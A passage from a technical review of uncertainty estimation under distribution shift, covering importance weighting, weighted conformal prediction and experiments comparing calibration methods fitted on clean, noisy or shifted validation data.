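Another remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the effective sample size in the example rises from 12 to 34, but the group's share of the weight falls from 91% to 51% and the estimated loss from 1.01 to 0.61. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on unknowns such as the noise level and the degree of misspecification. In practice people use simple rules. For example, *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026) sets the power (about 0.36) so that the effective sample size is 30% of the test set.

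Developers rarely know the ratio q/p, but they can estimate it from unlabelled deployment inputs. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to distinguish recorded inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from deployment, the input's weight is proportional to c/(1 − c). This is 9 when c is 0.9 and 99 when c is 0.99, so small errors in c near 1 change the weight a lot. One of their classifiers sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped c at 0.99.

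The weights are easier to estimate if one simple variable explains the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine a second hospital that, for privacy, discloses only the fraction of its patients with some sensitive attribute, such as being female. If patients of each sex are otherwise alike at both hospitals, the weight is a ratio of two proportions. With 50% women at the first hospital and 80% at the second, errors on women get a weight of 1.6 and errors on men 0.4, and 100 errors have an effective sample size of about 74.

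### Inputs missing from the record

Where p(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined and there is no recorded error to weight. The effective sample size may not reflect this gap. Suppose the record contains only adults, while half of the patients in deployment are children. Every adult gets the same weight, 0.5, so the effective sample size is the full 100, even though the weighted errors describe only the adults.

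Developers therefore also need to check the deployment inputs. The classifier that estimates the weights would identify the children almost perfectly and give them very large weights. *proxymate* (2026), a method for checking and adjusting estimates based on proxy measurements, computes the effective sample size and also compares the distribution of each input variable directly.

Theorems about weighting often require more than overlap between the record and deployment. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) assumes that the ratio is bounded, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much other work assumes either a bound or exact knowledge of the ratio. The shifted normal distributions above overlap everywhere, but their ratio is unbounded. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift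 Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) weights the deployment inputs as well as the recorded ones, which gives a larger effective sample size than ordinary reweighting.

### Conformal prediction under covariate shift

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns recorded errors into prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage, the probability that an interval contains the true outcome. In the simplest version, developers take 99 held-out cases, sort the main predictor's absolute errors on them, and use the 90th smallest as the margin on either side of every new prediction. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when sorted with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin.

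Conformal prediction works for any main predictor, however bad, and for any distribution. It also works if developers first divide each error by an error predictor's estimate for that input, provided they trained the error predictor on other data. The intervals are then wider where the predicted error is larger. Conformal prediction corrects the overall scale of these estimates but not their ranking.

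The guarantee fails if the inputs shift, and Tibshirani and colleagues restore it with importance weights. For a new input x, recorded error i gets the share

w(xᵢ) / ( Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x) )

and the new input's own share, w(x) over the same total, counts as an infinitely large error. The margin is the smallest value at which the shares of all errors up to that size reach 90%. Coverage is then at least 90% if three conditions hold: only the inputs shift, the developer knows the ratio q/p (up to a constant factor), and every kind of input in deployment can also occur in the record.

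In the example with 100 validation cases, a new patient from the group with weight 9.1 has 9.1/109.1, or 8.3%, of the total weight, and so does each of the group's ten recorded errors. A 90% interval must therefore be at least as wide as the largest of those ten errors. A 95% interval would be infinite, because all the recorded errors together have only 91.7% of the weight. An infinite interval is useless as a prediction, but it shows the user that there is too little data on this kind of patient. An error predictor would give a finite estimate without showing that the data is insufficient.

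Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data to create a shift in two of the five inputs. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more from split to split than ordinary intervals' coverage had without the shift. With the true weights, the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation. The test was easy because there were few inputs and one of the two weight estimators could represent the shift exactly.

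Estimating the weights can make the result either more or less stable. In simulations with a correctly specified model of the shift, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) found that estimating the weights from a separate sample of source inputs increased the variance of the achieved error rate. Estimating them from the same inputs that supplied the errors added no variance, and with four times as many deployment inputs as errors, the variance was lower than with the true weights. For label shift, the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits a corresponding weighted method to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021).

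All these guarantees concern average coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose 95% intervals are always wrong for patients under 25 but right often enough for everyone else that average coverage is still 95%. Weighting takes the average over the deployment population instead, but it doesn't prevent this problem.

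### Shifts that the learner causes

When a learner chooses its own data, it also determines how its inputs shift. In *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study the case where an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose better ones. The distribution of the new proteins depends on the training data, including its measurement errors, but the relation between a protein and its properties stays the same. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

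Ordinary weighted conformal prediction assumes that the test input is independent of the training data, which is false here. Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by changing the weights. For each training protein and each possible value of the new protein's property, they compute the distribution of designs that the engineer's procedure would have used if the new protein, with that value, had replaced the training protein in the data. The training protein's weight is its probability under this distribution divided by its probability under the one that generated the training data. The engineer chooses the design procedure, and often how the training proteins are generated, and so often knows both distributions exactly and may not have to estimate the ratio.

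A simpler option is to train the model on part of the data and record its errors on the rest. Once the model is fixed, the held-out errors and the new proteins are independent, and ordinary weighting applies. A learner that chooses its own data can therefore still use ID errors, as long as it chooses only proteins that the original procedure could have produced.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, with 96 to 384 training examples. In the main experiments, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But when the engineer aggressively pursued high predicted brightness with few training examples, the method maintained coverage by widening the intervals so much that many included every brightness in the dataset and were of little or no use. In a second experiment, they used held-out errors on proteins that form the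 shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Coverage was again very close to 90%, but at the most aggressive setting this required more than 17% of the intervals to be infinite.

The theorem covers one round of design. It requires training data drawn independently from a single distribution, a condition that fails once the engineer adds the first designed proteins to the data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this one-round setting one-step feedback covariate shift and extends conformal prediction beyond it.

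### A guarantee that no method can give

A doctor would prefer intervals with 95% coverage for every individual patient. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about methods that guarantee such coverage at almost every input, for every possible distribution of the data. The intervals from these methods must have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability on its own. This holds for any finite amount of data, even without a distribution shift.

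The result holds because a continuous input, such as an exact blood pressure, almost never occurs twice. Without assumptions, outcomes at one value could be completely different from those at nearby values, and no finite sample could rule this out. But if outcomes change smoothly with the input, nearby cases are informative, and methods can approach the desired coverage as the data grow.

Weakening the coverage requirement does not help much. Suppose we require 95% coverage only for groups that make up at least 10% of patients. Intervals with 99.5% average coverage achieve this, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, its failure rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution. Guarantees become more practical when developers restrict the groups in advance, for instance to groups of similar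 patients.

This result also explains why weighted conformal prediction requires the ratio q/p. Intervals that kept their coverage under every possible shift would need that coverage at almost every input, because the patients in deployment might all be ones for whom the intervals fail.

Error predictors face a similar limit. The point-wise risk is a conditional mean, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites several proofs of similar impossibility results for inference on conditional means. The problem is worse in regions with no data. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to x², the recorded errors are compatible with a loss of either 4.7 or zero at x = 2, so any estimate based on them is wrong by at least 2.35 in one of the two cases.

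### Learning to report one's own ignorance

Another line of theory questions whether a model can learn its epistemic uncertainty from outcomes at all. A second-order predictor outputs a probability distribution over probabilities. For a coin, it outputs a distribution Q over the chance of heads θ, and a wide Q is supposed to express ignorance. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of epistemic uncertainty quantification through loss minimisation*, analysed the losses that researchers had proposed for training such models. One option is the squared loss averaged over Q, with y = 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If θ̄ is the mean of Q, this equals

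E_Q[ (θ − y)² ] = (θ̄ − y)² + Var_Q(θ)

Any spread in Q increases the loss, so the loss is lowest when Q has none. After seven heads in ten tosses, the trained model puts all of Q on a 0.7 chance of heads, and after a single toss that lands heads, it puts all of Q on a chance of 1.

To prevent this, researchers added a penalty, weighted by a constant λ, for departing from a uniform Q. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small, the model still reports certainty regardless of the amount of data, and if λ is too large, it reports uncertainty even with unlimited data. They also simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the reported uncertainty on a scale from 0 to about 10. Although the evidence was equally strong each time, the average rose with λ, from 0 at λ = 0.00001 to 4.9 at λ = 0.1 and 8.2 at λ = 10.

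Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the criticism from these particular losses to broad classes of losses, for both classification and regression. A loss is proper if a learner can do no better than to report its actual belief. They proved that no proper loss exists under certain conditions, though these conditions don't cover every possible loss.

Suppose one learner knows that a coin is fair, while another knows only that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Both expect heads with probability 0.5, so under any loss based on a single toss, a given report has the same expected loss for one learner as for the other. No such loss can therefore make the honest report uniquely best for each learner. Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish the two cases, as two labels per image do in tests of higher-order calibration.

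### How far the objection reaches DEUP

An error predictor has an easier target, the mean of losses that developers can actually record, so the theorems don't apply to it. The 2022 paper itself describes DEUP as a separate approach. (Both papers use the phrase "direct epistemic uncertainty prediction", but they mean second-order predictors.)

The difficulty returns when DEUP subtracts the aleatoric part. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to every case. Its log loss is 0.69 whatever the outcome. If the true probability is 0.5, the excess risk is zero, and if the true probability is 0.99, it is 0.64. The recorded errors are the same in both situations, so the estimate of excess risk depends entirely on separate information about the noise. The error predictor also doesn't measure the uncertainty of its own estimate, which matters most where it has few errors to learn from.

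Bengs and colleagues raise another problem that does affect error predictors. A learner should report high uncertainty when it has seen little data but not when it has seen a lot, and a loss that compares one report with one outcome doesn't account for how much it has seen. Similarly, a main predictor might have a loss of 4 at some input and, after retraining on nearby examples, a loss of 0.1 at the same input. An error predictor that sees only the input and trains on both records would learn a value in between.

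Lahlou and colleagues reply that the error predictor should also receive the dataset on which the main predictor trained. Each of the error predictor's training examples then gives the main predictor's loss at an input after training on a particular dataset, so it can learn that errors shrink as data accumulate. Since a whole dataset is an unwieldy input, they summarise it with the two features mentioned earlier (the model's variance and how common the input is in the training data) and a marker for whether the input is in the training set. In their experiments, the input alone was not enough, and these features were critical for reliable estimates.

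The reply answers the objection about changing knowledge, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. The error predictor must now generalise to new datasets as well as new inputs, and Lahlou and colleagues say only that a good learning algorithm could do this "in principle". Knowing the dataset also doesn't help to separate noise from ignorance.

### Consequences for the choice of errors

The developers at the first hospital can begin by training a classifier to distinguish their X-rays from unlabelled ones from the second. If the classifier can hardly tell them apart, ordinary ID errors will probably be enough, provided the relation between image and disease is the same at both hospitals. If it can tell them apart but the weights stay moderate, reweighted ID errors can substitute for errors from the second hospital, without the need to label its X-rays.

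If the weights are extreme, labelling new cases is better than reweighting old ones. In the example with an effective sample size of 12, a dozen labelled cases chosen at random from deployment would be as informative as the whole reweighted record. Labelling 40 more patients from the underrepresented group and recomputing the weights would raise the effective sample size to 60. For kinds of patient that the record lacks entirely, such as the children in the earlier example, only real OOD errors provide evidence that doesn't depend on extrapolation.

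These theorems give much less support for training on artificial OOD errors, such as mistakes on distorted images. If a distortion never occurs in deployment, q(x) is zero and importance weighting discards the error. Training on such errors can still help if what the error predictor learns carries over to real unfamiliar images, but only experiments can show whether it does.

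## Experiments on calibrating classifiers with ordinary and shifted validation data

A calibration method is the simplest kind of error predictor. It uses a validation set to learn how often a classifier is right at each level of confidence. Researchers can change only the validation set and keep the classifier and the method the same, so calibration experiments are among the most direct tests of which errors to learn from.

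### Calibration fitted on clean data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on images, text and online advertisements and tuned every method on unshifted data. Their main image datasets were CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They tested the classifiers on copies of these photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and pixelation, at five intensities each. For the advertisements, where the task was to predict clicks, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

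The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of four of the methods. Dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, and the ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Each cell gives the median over the shifted versions of the dataset, followed by the upper quartile, which reflects the harder shifts.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
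|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling on clean data | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on the original images and under mild distortion, but it helped less as the distortion grew. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the median calibration error by about 60% and the upper-quartile error by less than 40%. On the advertisements it made calibration worse.

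Ensembles did best on the images overall. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than ordinary ones, so the advantage did not come from size alone. On the advertisements, however, the ensemble had a slightly higher calibration error than the unadjusted network. Ovadia and colleagues did not fit any calibrator on shifted data, so their results show how calibration on clean data fails but not whether using shifted data would have helped.

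Some newer networks are better calibrated under shift even before any adjustment. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, averaged the ECE over clean ImageNet photographs and 18 kinds of distortion. Before calibration, a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had an average ECE of 0.038, while ResNet-152, a standard older design, had 0.105. Two networks similar to ResNet-152 but trained on far more data had 0.117 and 0.154, so more data alone did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling on clean data improved all three older networks but slightly worsened the transformer, to 0.042.

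### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

If a classifier gives each class k a raw score zₖ, temperature scaling with a temperature of T produces these probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the scores for three classes are 4, 2 and 0. With T = 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.87, and with T = 2 it gets 0.67. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the validation set. Dividing the scores by T never changes which class scores highest, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

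Isotonic regression instead fits a step function from the classifier's confidence to the observed accuracy. The function can have many steps but can never decrease. Suppose a validation set has equally many predictions at confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with accuracies of 50%, 40%, 70% and 85% respectively. Accuracy is lower at 0.7 than at 0.6, so the method replaces both values with their average. It then maps 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.45, 0.8 to 0.70 and 0.9 to 0.85. With more than two classes, the usual version fits a separate function for each class, which can change which class has the highest probability and therefore the classifier's accuracy.

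### Tuning on noisy images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, tested directly whether calibrators should learn from shifted errors. They fitted each calibrator twice, once on the ordinary validation set and once on a noisy version of it. They made the noisy version by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel at ten levels, chosen so that the classifier's accuracy fell in equal steps from its normal value to chance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a normal accuracy of 91%, the steps would run from 91% to 10%, and accuracy on the whole noisy set would be about 50%.

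They tested the calibrators on 28 other kinds of perturbation, each at ten strengths. For the CIFAR-10 networks, these were nine geometric changes, such as rotation, shear and zoom. For the ImageNet networks, they were 19 distortions of the kind Ovadia and colleagues used. The CIFAR-10 tests are the stricter check of whether learning from noise carries over to other shifts, because a rotated image looks nothing like a noisy one, while some of the ImageNet distortions were forms of noise. The table shows the average ECE over all these tests for the 11 networks.

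| Network | No calibration | Temperature, clean | Temperature, noisy | Isotonic, clean | Isotonic, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10 MobileNetv2 | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.165 | 0.079 |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
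| ImageNet ResNet152 | 0.129 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet DenseNet169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet EfficientNetB7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet MobileNetv2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

Noisy validation data lowered the error of isotonic regression for all 11 networks and the error of temperature scaling for nine. With temperature scaling, the error of VGG19 on CIFAR-10 fell by two thirds, from 0.158 to 0.053, but the error of VGG19 on ImageNet doubled from 0.045 to 0.093, and that of ResNet50 rose very slightly. Tomani and colleagues write that their approach beat ordinary tuning for all networks, but these last two results are exceptions. Across the five calibration methods they tested, noisy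 data helped in 51 of 55 comparisons.

The exceptions probably arose because the validation noise was much harsher than some of the test distortions. At the strongest noise level, accuracy on the validation images fell to chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes. By comparison, a classifier that was right on 75% of clean photographs was still right on 57% when the brightness distortion was at full strength and 41% when fog was. VGG19 was already fairly well calibrated under these distortions, so a temperature that suited the noisy images may have lowered its confidence too far.

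Isotonic regression fitted on clean images left six of the seven ImageNet networks worse calibrated under shift than they were without calibration. Temperature scaling on clean images also worsened the calibration of EfficientNetB7 and MobileNetv2 under shift. This could happen if the networks were underconfident on clean images, as in the chest X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues, where scaling raised the confidence of wrong answers at another hospital system.

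The results also depend on the kind of perturbation. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, Tomani and colleagues tried a validation set made with speckle noise, blur, spatter and altered colour saturation instead of Gaussian noise. The error of temperature scaling was 0.102, lower than with clean data (0.158) but about twice as high as with Gaussian noise (0.053). They conclude that Gaussian noise represents shifts in general, but its ten levels may simply have given a more suitable mix of easy and hard images.

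All these shifts were artificial, so they also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. For the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, noisy tuning improved the calibration of a ResNet50 with every method. It also lowered the network's confidence on ObjectNet's other classes, which no calibrator had met in tuning. (Training an estimator on unfamiliar classes directly is a separate approach with its own experiments.)

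### The cost on familiar images

When Tomani and colleagues tuned temperature scaling on noisy images, its calibration error on clean, in-distribution ImageNet photographs was about as high as the uncalibrated network's. Isotonic regression, also tuned on noisy images, had an error on clean photographs close to that of the best ordinary methods.

Their explanation is that temperature scaling has only one free parameter, too few to suit both clean and shifted images. Suppose a two-class network gives its predictions log-odds of 4 on clean images (a confidence of 0.98) and 2 on noisy ones (0.88), and it is right on 98% of the clean images and 60% of the noisy ones. The clean images need a temperature of about 1, and the noisy ones need 4.9. A temperature of 4.9 would lower the confidence on clean images to 0.69, far below the true accuracy. Isotonic regression can leave 0.98 unchanged and map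 0.88 to 0.60.

That solution works only because the two groups have different scores. If the noisy images also had a score of 4, isotonic regression would have to give both groups the same confidence, just as an error predictor gives the same estimate to all inputs with the same variance score.

But the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. Tomani and colleagues also tested temperature scaling followed by isotonic regression. This combination has as many adjustable steps as isotonic regression alone, but it also lost much of its calibration on clean images. They present their explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not vary the number of parameters alone.

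Isotonic regression barely changed the accuracy of the ImageNet networks, but in a test on CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy substantially when the validation set was small. A hospital with a few hundred labelled X-rays might therefore have to use the simpler method and choose which patients to calibrate it for.

### Matching the difficulty of the new data

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, argue that the share of wrong answers in the validation set explains much of this pattern. They define a dataset's difficulty as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. Their ordinary ImageNet validation set had a difficulty of 0.27, which corresponds to 79% accuracy. They selected images from it to create easier and harder sets, then used each to calibrate the same network. Calibration on ordinary test images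 was good when the set's difficulty was close to 0.27 and worse when it was much higher or lower. All the images in this experiment were ordinary ones, so changing the proportion of wrong answers was enough to worsen calibration.

Their method, Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble (ACE), uses this effect to prepare for shifted data without collecting any. It has four steps:

1. Fit one calibrator on the ordinary validation set.
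2. Build a hard set from the same images by keeping all the wrong answers and a random sample of the right ones, so that there are ten wrong answers for every right one. Fit a second calibrator on this set.
3. Divide the network's average confidence on the new, unlabelled images by its average confidence on the validation set. Call the result α.
4. Combine the scores from the two calibrators, with weight α on the first and 1 − α on the second.

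If the average confidence is 0.8 on the validation set and 0.6 on the new images, the ordinary calibrator gets a weight α of 0.75 and the hard one gets 0.25. When the new images resemble the validation images, α is close to 1 and ACE reduces to ordinary calibration.

All the errors in the hard set are ID, but they are overrepresented. In the ImageNet experiment, the set included all of the roughly 5,350 images the network got wrong but only about 535 of the 19,650 it got right. If the network is normally right on 90% of a group of images, it would be right on only about 20% of those that remain in the hard set. That accuracy is too low for ordinary ID images, but it resembles the effect of a shift that makes mistakes more common at every level of confidence.

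With temperature scaling on a ResNet-152, ACE lowered the ECE from 0.158 to 0.104 on black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes and from 0.105 to 0.067 on artistic renditions. It made little difference on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs that differs only mildly from the original. Calibration on ordinary test images stayed about the same.

Zou and colleagues also compared ACE with adding Gaussian noise to the validation set, using a calibrator that fits a smooth curve instead of a temperature. They tested three networks on six shifted datasets. On the three versions of ImageNet-V2, noise raised the calibration error in eight of nine comparisons. On sketches, renditions and photographs selected to fool a classifier, noise lowered it in all nine. For the ResNet-152, noise raised the error from 0.013 to 0.093 on one version of ImageNet-V2 but lowered it from 0.131 to 0.029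 on the renditions. The corresponding errors with ACE were 0.011 and 0.069. Noise can therefore work better than ACE under a severe shift but badly under a mild one, so developers who don't know which to expect are safer with a method that adapts.

ACE adapts only if the network's confidence falls when its accuracy does. On the photographs selected to fool a classifier, the ResNet-152 still had an ECE of 0.381 after temperature scaling with ACE, compared with 0.426 without ACE. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may be a poor guide to some kinds of shift, such as attacks on the classifier.

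### Using distance from the training data

Another way to handle both clean and shifted images is to give the calibrator more information about each one. Density-aware calibration (DAC), the method that Tomani and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the single temperature with one that depends on the input:

T(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + …

Here sₗ(x) measures how far the image is from the training images inside layer l of the network, as the distance to the k-th nearest one, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on cannot be negative, so being farther from the training images can never raise the confidence of a prediction. With w₀ = 1 and a single layer with a weight of 2, an image at a distance of 0.2 would get a temperature of 1.4, and one at 0.9 would get 2.8.

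DAC learns its weights from an ordinary validation set and needs no shifted images. If the network is overconfident on the more unusual clean images, DAC learns to lower the network's confidence as distance grows. It relies on the same relationship holding at much larger distances. Developers can apply DAC first and then calibrate the adjusted scores with another method.

The 2023 experiments combined DAC with five calibration methods on 12 networks. Adding DAC lowered the average ECE over clean and distorted images in 59 of 60 cases, though in a few the difference was tiny. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, it reduced the error of temperature scaling from 0.115 to 0.065. The exception was DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100, where the error of one flexible method rose from 0.110 to 0.150. Even the vision transformer improved a little, from 0.038 without calibration to 0.033 with the best combination. Calibration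 on clean images changed little in most cases.

The distances in the network's inner layers were more useful than those in its final scores, which are all that most calibration methods use. DAC helped much less when it used only the final scores. This supports the theoretical point that a more informative input can improve an error predictor more than a different mix of errors can.

The researchers also varied the size of the clean validation set from 10% to 100% of the available images. Larger sets improved calibration on clean images but worsened it on heavily distorted ones, which they attribute to overfitting to the ID data. Extra ID data did not help in Young's example of two input types, but here it was harmful, because the weights that worked best on clean images were not the ones that worked best on distorted images.

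Developers with labelled data from several places could also calibrate on all of it. Yu and colleagues proposed one such method, multi-domain temperature scaling, in 2022. For an X-ray program, the domains could be different hospitals. Tomani and colleagues object that calibrating on several domains or on artificial shifts requires knowledge of the application, may work only for the kinds of shift that developers anticipated, and can worsen ID calibration. The first objection matters less where data from several sites already exists, as it does for many medical tasks.

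### Recent tests on satellite images and graphs

Calibrating on clean data is still unreliable in some applications, even with newer networks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, on satellite and aerial images. Eight had been trained on such images and most of the others on ordinary photographs. The researchers attached a simple linear classifier to each encoder and fitted a temperature on 400 clean images per dataset. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

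At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and the classifiers became badly overconfident. Temperature scaling slightly increased the average expected calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders trained on satellite and aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on ordinary photographs. The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07), so clean tests did not show which encoder to prefer.

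Lehmann and colleagues also tried ensembles of five linear classifiers. These helped somewhat at the middle level of cloud but still left large calibration errors, and for one encoder they made calibration worse at the highest level. The ensembles in the 2019 study consisted of whole networks, whereas these five classifiers all used the same encoder, so they could easily share its mistakes. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108, so Bayesian methods can involve the same trade-off as tuning on noise.

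The encoders trained on satellite and aerial images may have been more overconfident because their internal representations changed less when the images deteriorated. The linear classifier's confidence would then have fallen less. The evidence for this is only a correlation across 15 encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, had a stable representation but was the least overconfident. If the explanation is right, DAC may also work poorly with such encoders, because it relies on distorted images being far from the training data inside the network. Lehmann and colleagues did not test DAC or any calibrator fitted on cloudy images, so the study shows that calibrating on clean data was inadequate but not which alternative would have worked.

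Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, gives a mathematical account of why a temperature from old data fails. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as the accounts in a payment system, partly by averaging information from each node's neighbours. Suppose there are two equally common classes. The network's score, in log-odds, is normally distributed around m for nodes of one class and around −m for the other, with variance s². By Bayes's rule, a score of t then corresponds to true log-odds of 2mt/s². With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a prediction with a positive score t has

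stated confidence = σ(t)  and  accuracy = σ(κt), where κ = 2m/s²

The network is calibrated if κ = 1, overconfident if κ < 1 and underconfident if κ > 1. The best temperature is 1/κ. Calibrating on the old graph sets κ to 1 there, but κ changes on a new graph where nodes have more or fewer neighbours of their own class.

Suppose 80% of the links in the old graph join nodes of the same class, and the features are moderately noisy (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 in Bahi's formula). If that share falls to 60% in the new graph, κ falls to 0.28, and predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 65% of the time. If the share rises to 90%, κ rises to 1.61, and predictions with that confidence are right 97% of the time. The first case needs a temperature of 3.6 and the second needs 0.62. More labels from the old graph would not help the developers choose between these temperatures.

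Bahi then added noise to the features of five real graphs and compared three ways to choose the temperature. The first fits it on labels from the original data. The second, called STAC, estimates accuracy on the shifted data without using labels from that data, based on the network's confidence and how often its predictions change after small perturbations. It then picks the temperature that makes the average confidence equal to this estimate. The third fits the temperature on labels from the shifted data.

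| Graph | No calibration | Original labels | No new labels (STAC) | Labels from shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

Fitting the temperature on the original data reduced the calibration error on four of the five graphs but did not eliminate it. STAC had roughly halved the error on simulated graphs, but on every real graph it was worse than no calibration. On amazon-ratings, it estimated an accuracy of 81%, while the true accuracy was 38%. Fitting only the temperature, a single number, on labels from the shifted data brought the ECE to 0.024 or lower on every graph.

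Fitting one number does not require many labels. If the true accuracy were 38%, an estimate from 200 randomly chosen cases would have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, whereas STAC was wrong by 43 points. Developers who plan to use a classifier at one new hospital may therefore gain more from a few hundred labelled X-rays from that hospital than from any artificial distortion they create.

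## Experiments on training estimators with artificially unfamiliar examples

Developers often need an uncertainty estimator before they have any labelled cases from the places where they will use it. For example, a program for reading X-rays may go to dozens of hospitals, some with scanners that nobody has built yet. Researchers therefore create unfamiliar examples from the data they already have. They hide some classes from the main predictor during its training, borrow images from unrelated collections, or generate artificial inputs. Some researchers then run the main predictor on these examples and record its actual loss, while others only label the examples "uncertain".

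### Holding out classes

Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on CIFAR-10 and obtained unfamiliar images by hiding two of its ten classes at a time:

1. Divide the ten classes into five pairs. For each pair, train a classifier on the other eight classes. On the same eight, train a density estimator, which measures how common an image is in the training data, and a model that supplies a variance.
2. Run each classifier on the two classes it has never seen and record its losses.
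3. Train one error predictor on the losses from all five rounds. Its inputs are the density, the variance and a marker for whether the image was in the training set. It does not receive the image itself.
4. Retrain the classifier, the density estimator and the variance model on all ten classes, and apply the error predictor to new images.

Every class is unfamiliar in one round, so the method needs no outside data. But it assumes that density and variance relate to loss in the same way for the final classifier as for the five temporary ones.

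The losses on hidden classes come from the classifier's separate yes-or-no answers for each class. If fₖ(x) is the probability of "yes" for class k, the loss is

ℓ = −Σₖ [ yₖ log fₖ(x) + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − fₖ(x)) ]

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the object belongs to none of the classes, every yₖ is 0 and the loss becomes −Σₖ log(1 − fₖ(x)). Suppose a ten-class classifier sees a house number, gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 and gives each other class 0.01. Its loss is 2.39. If it gives "truck" only 0.1, the loss is 0.20.

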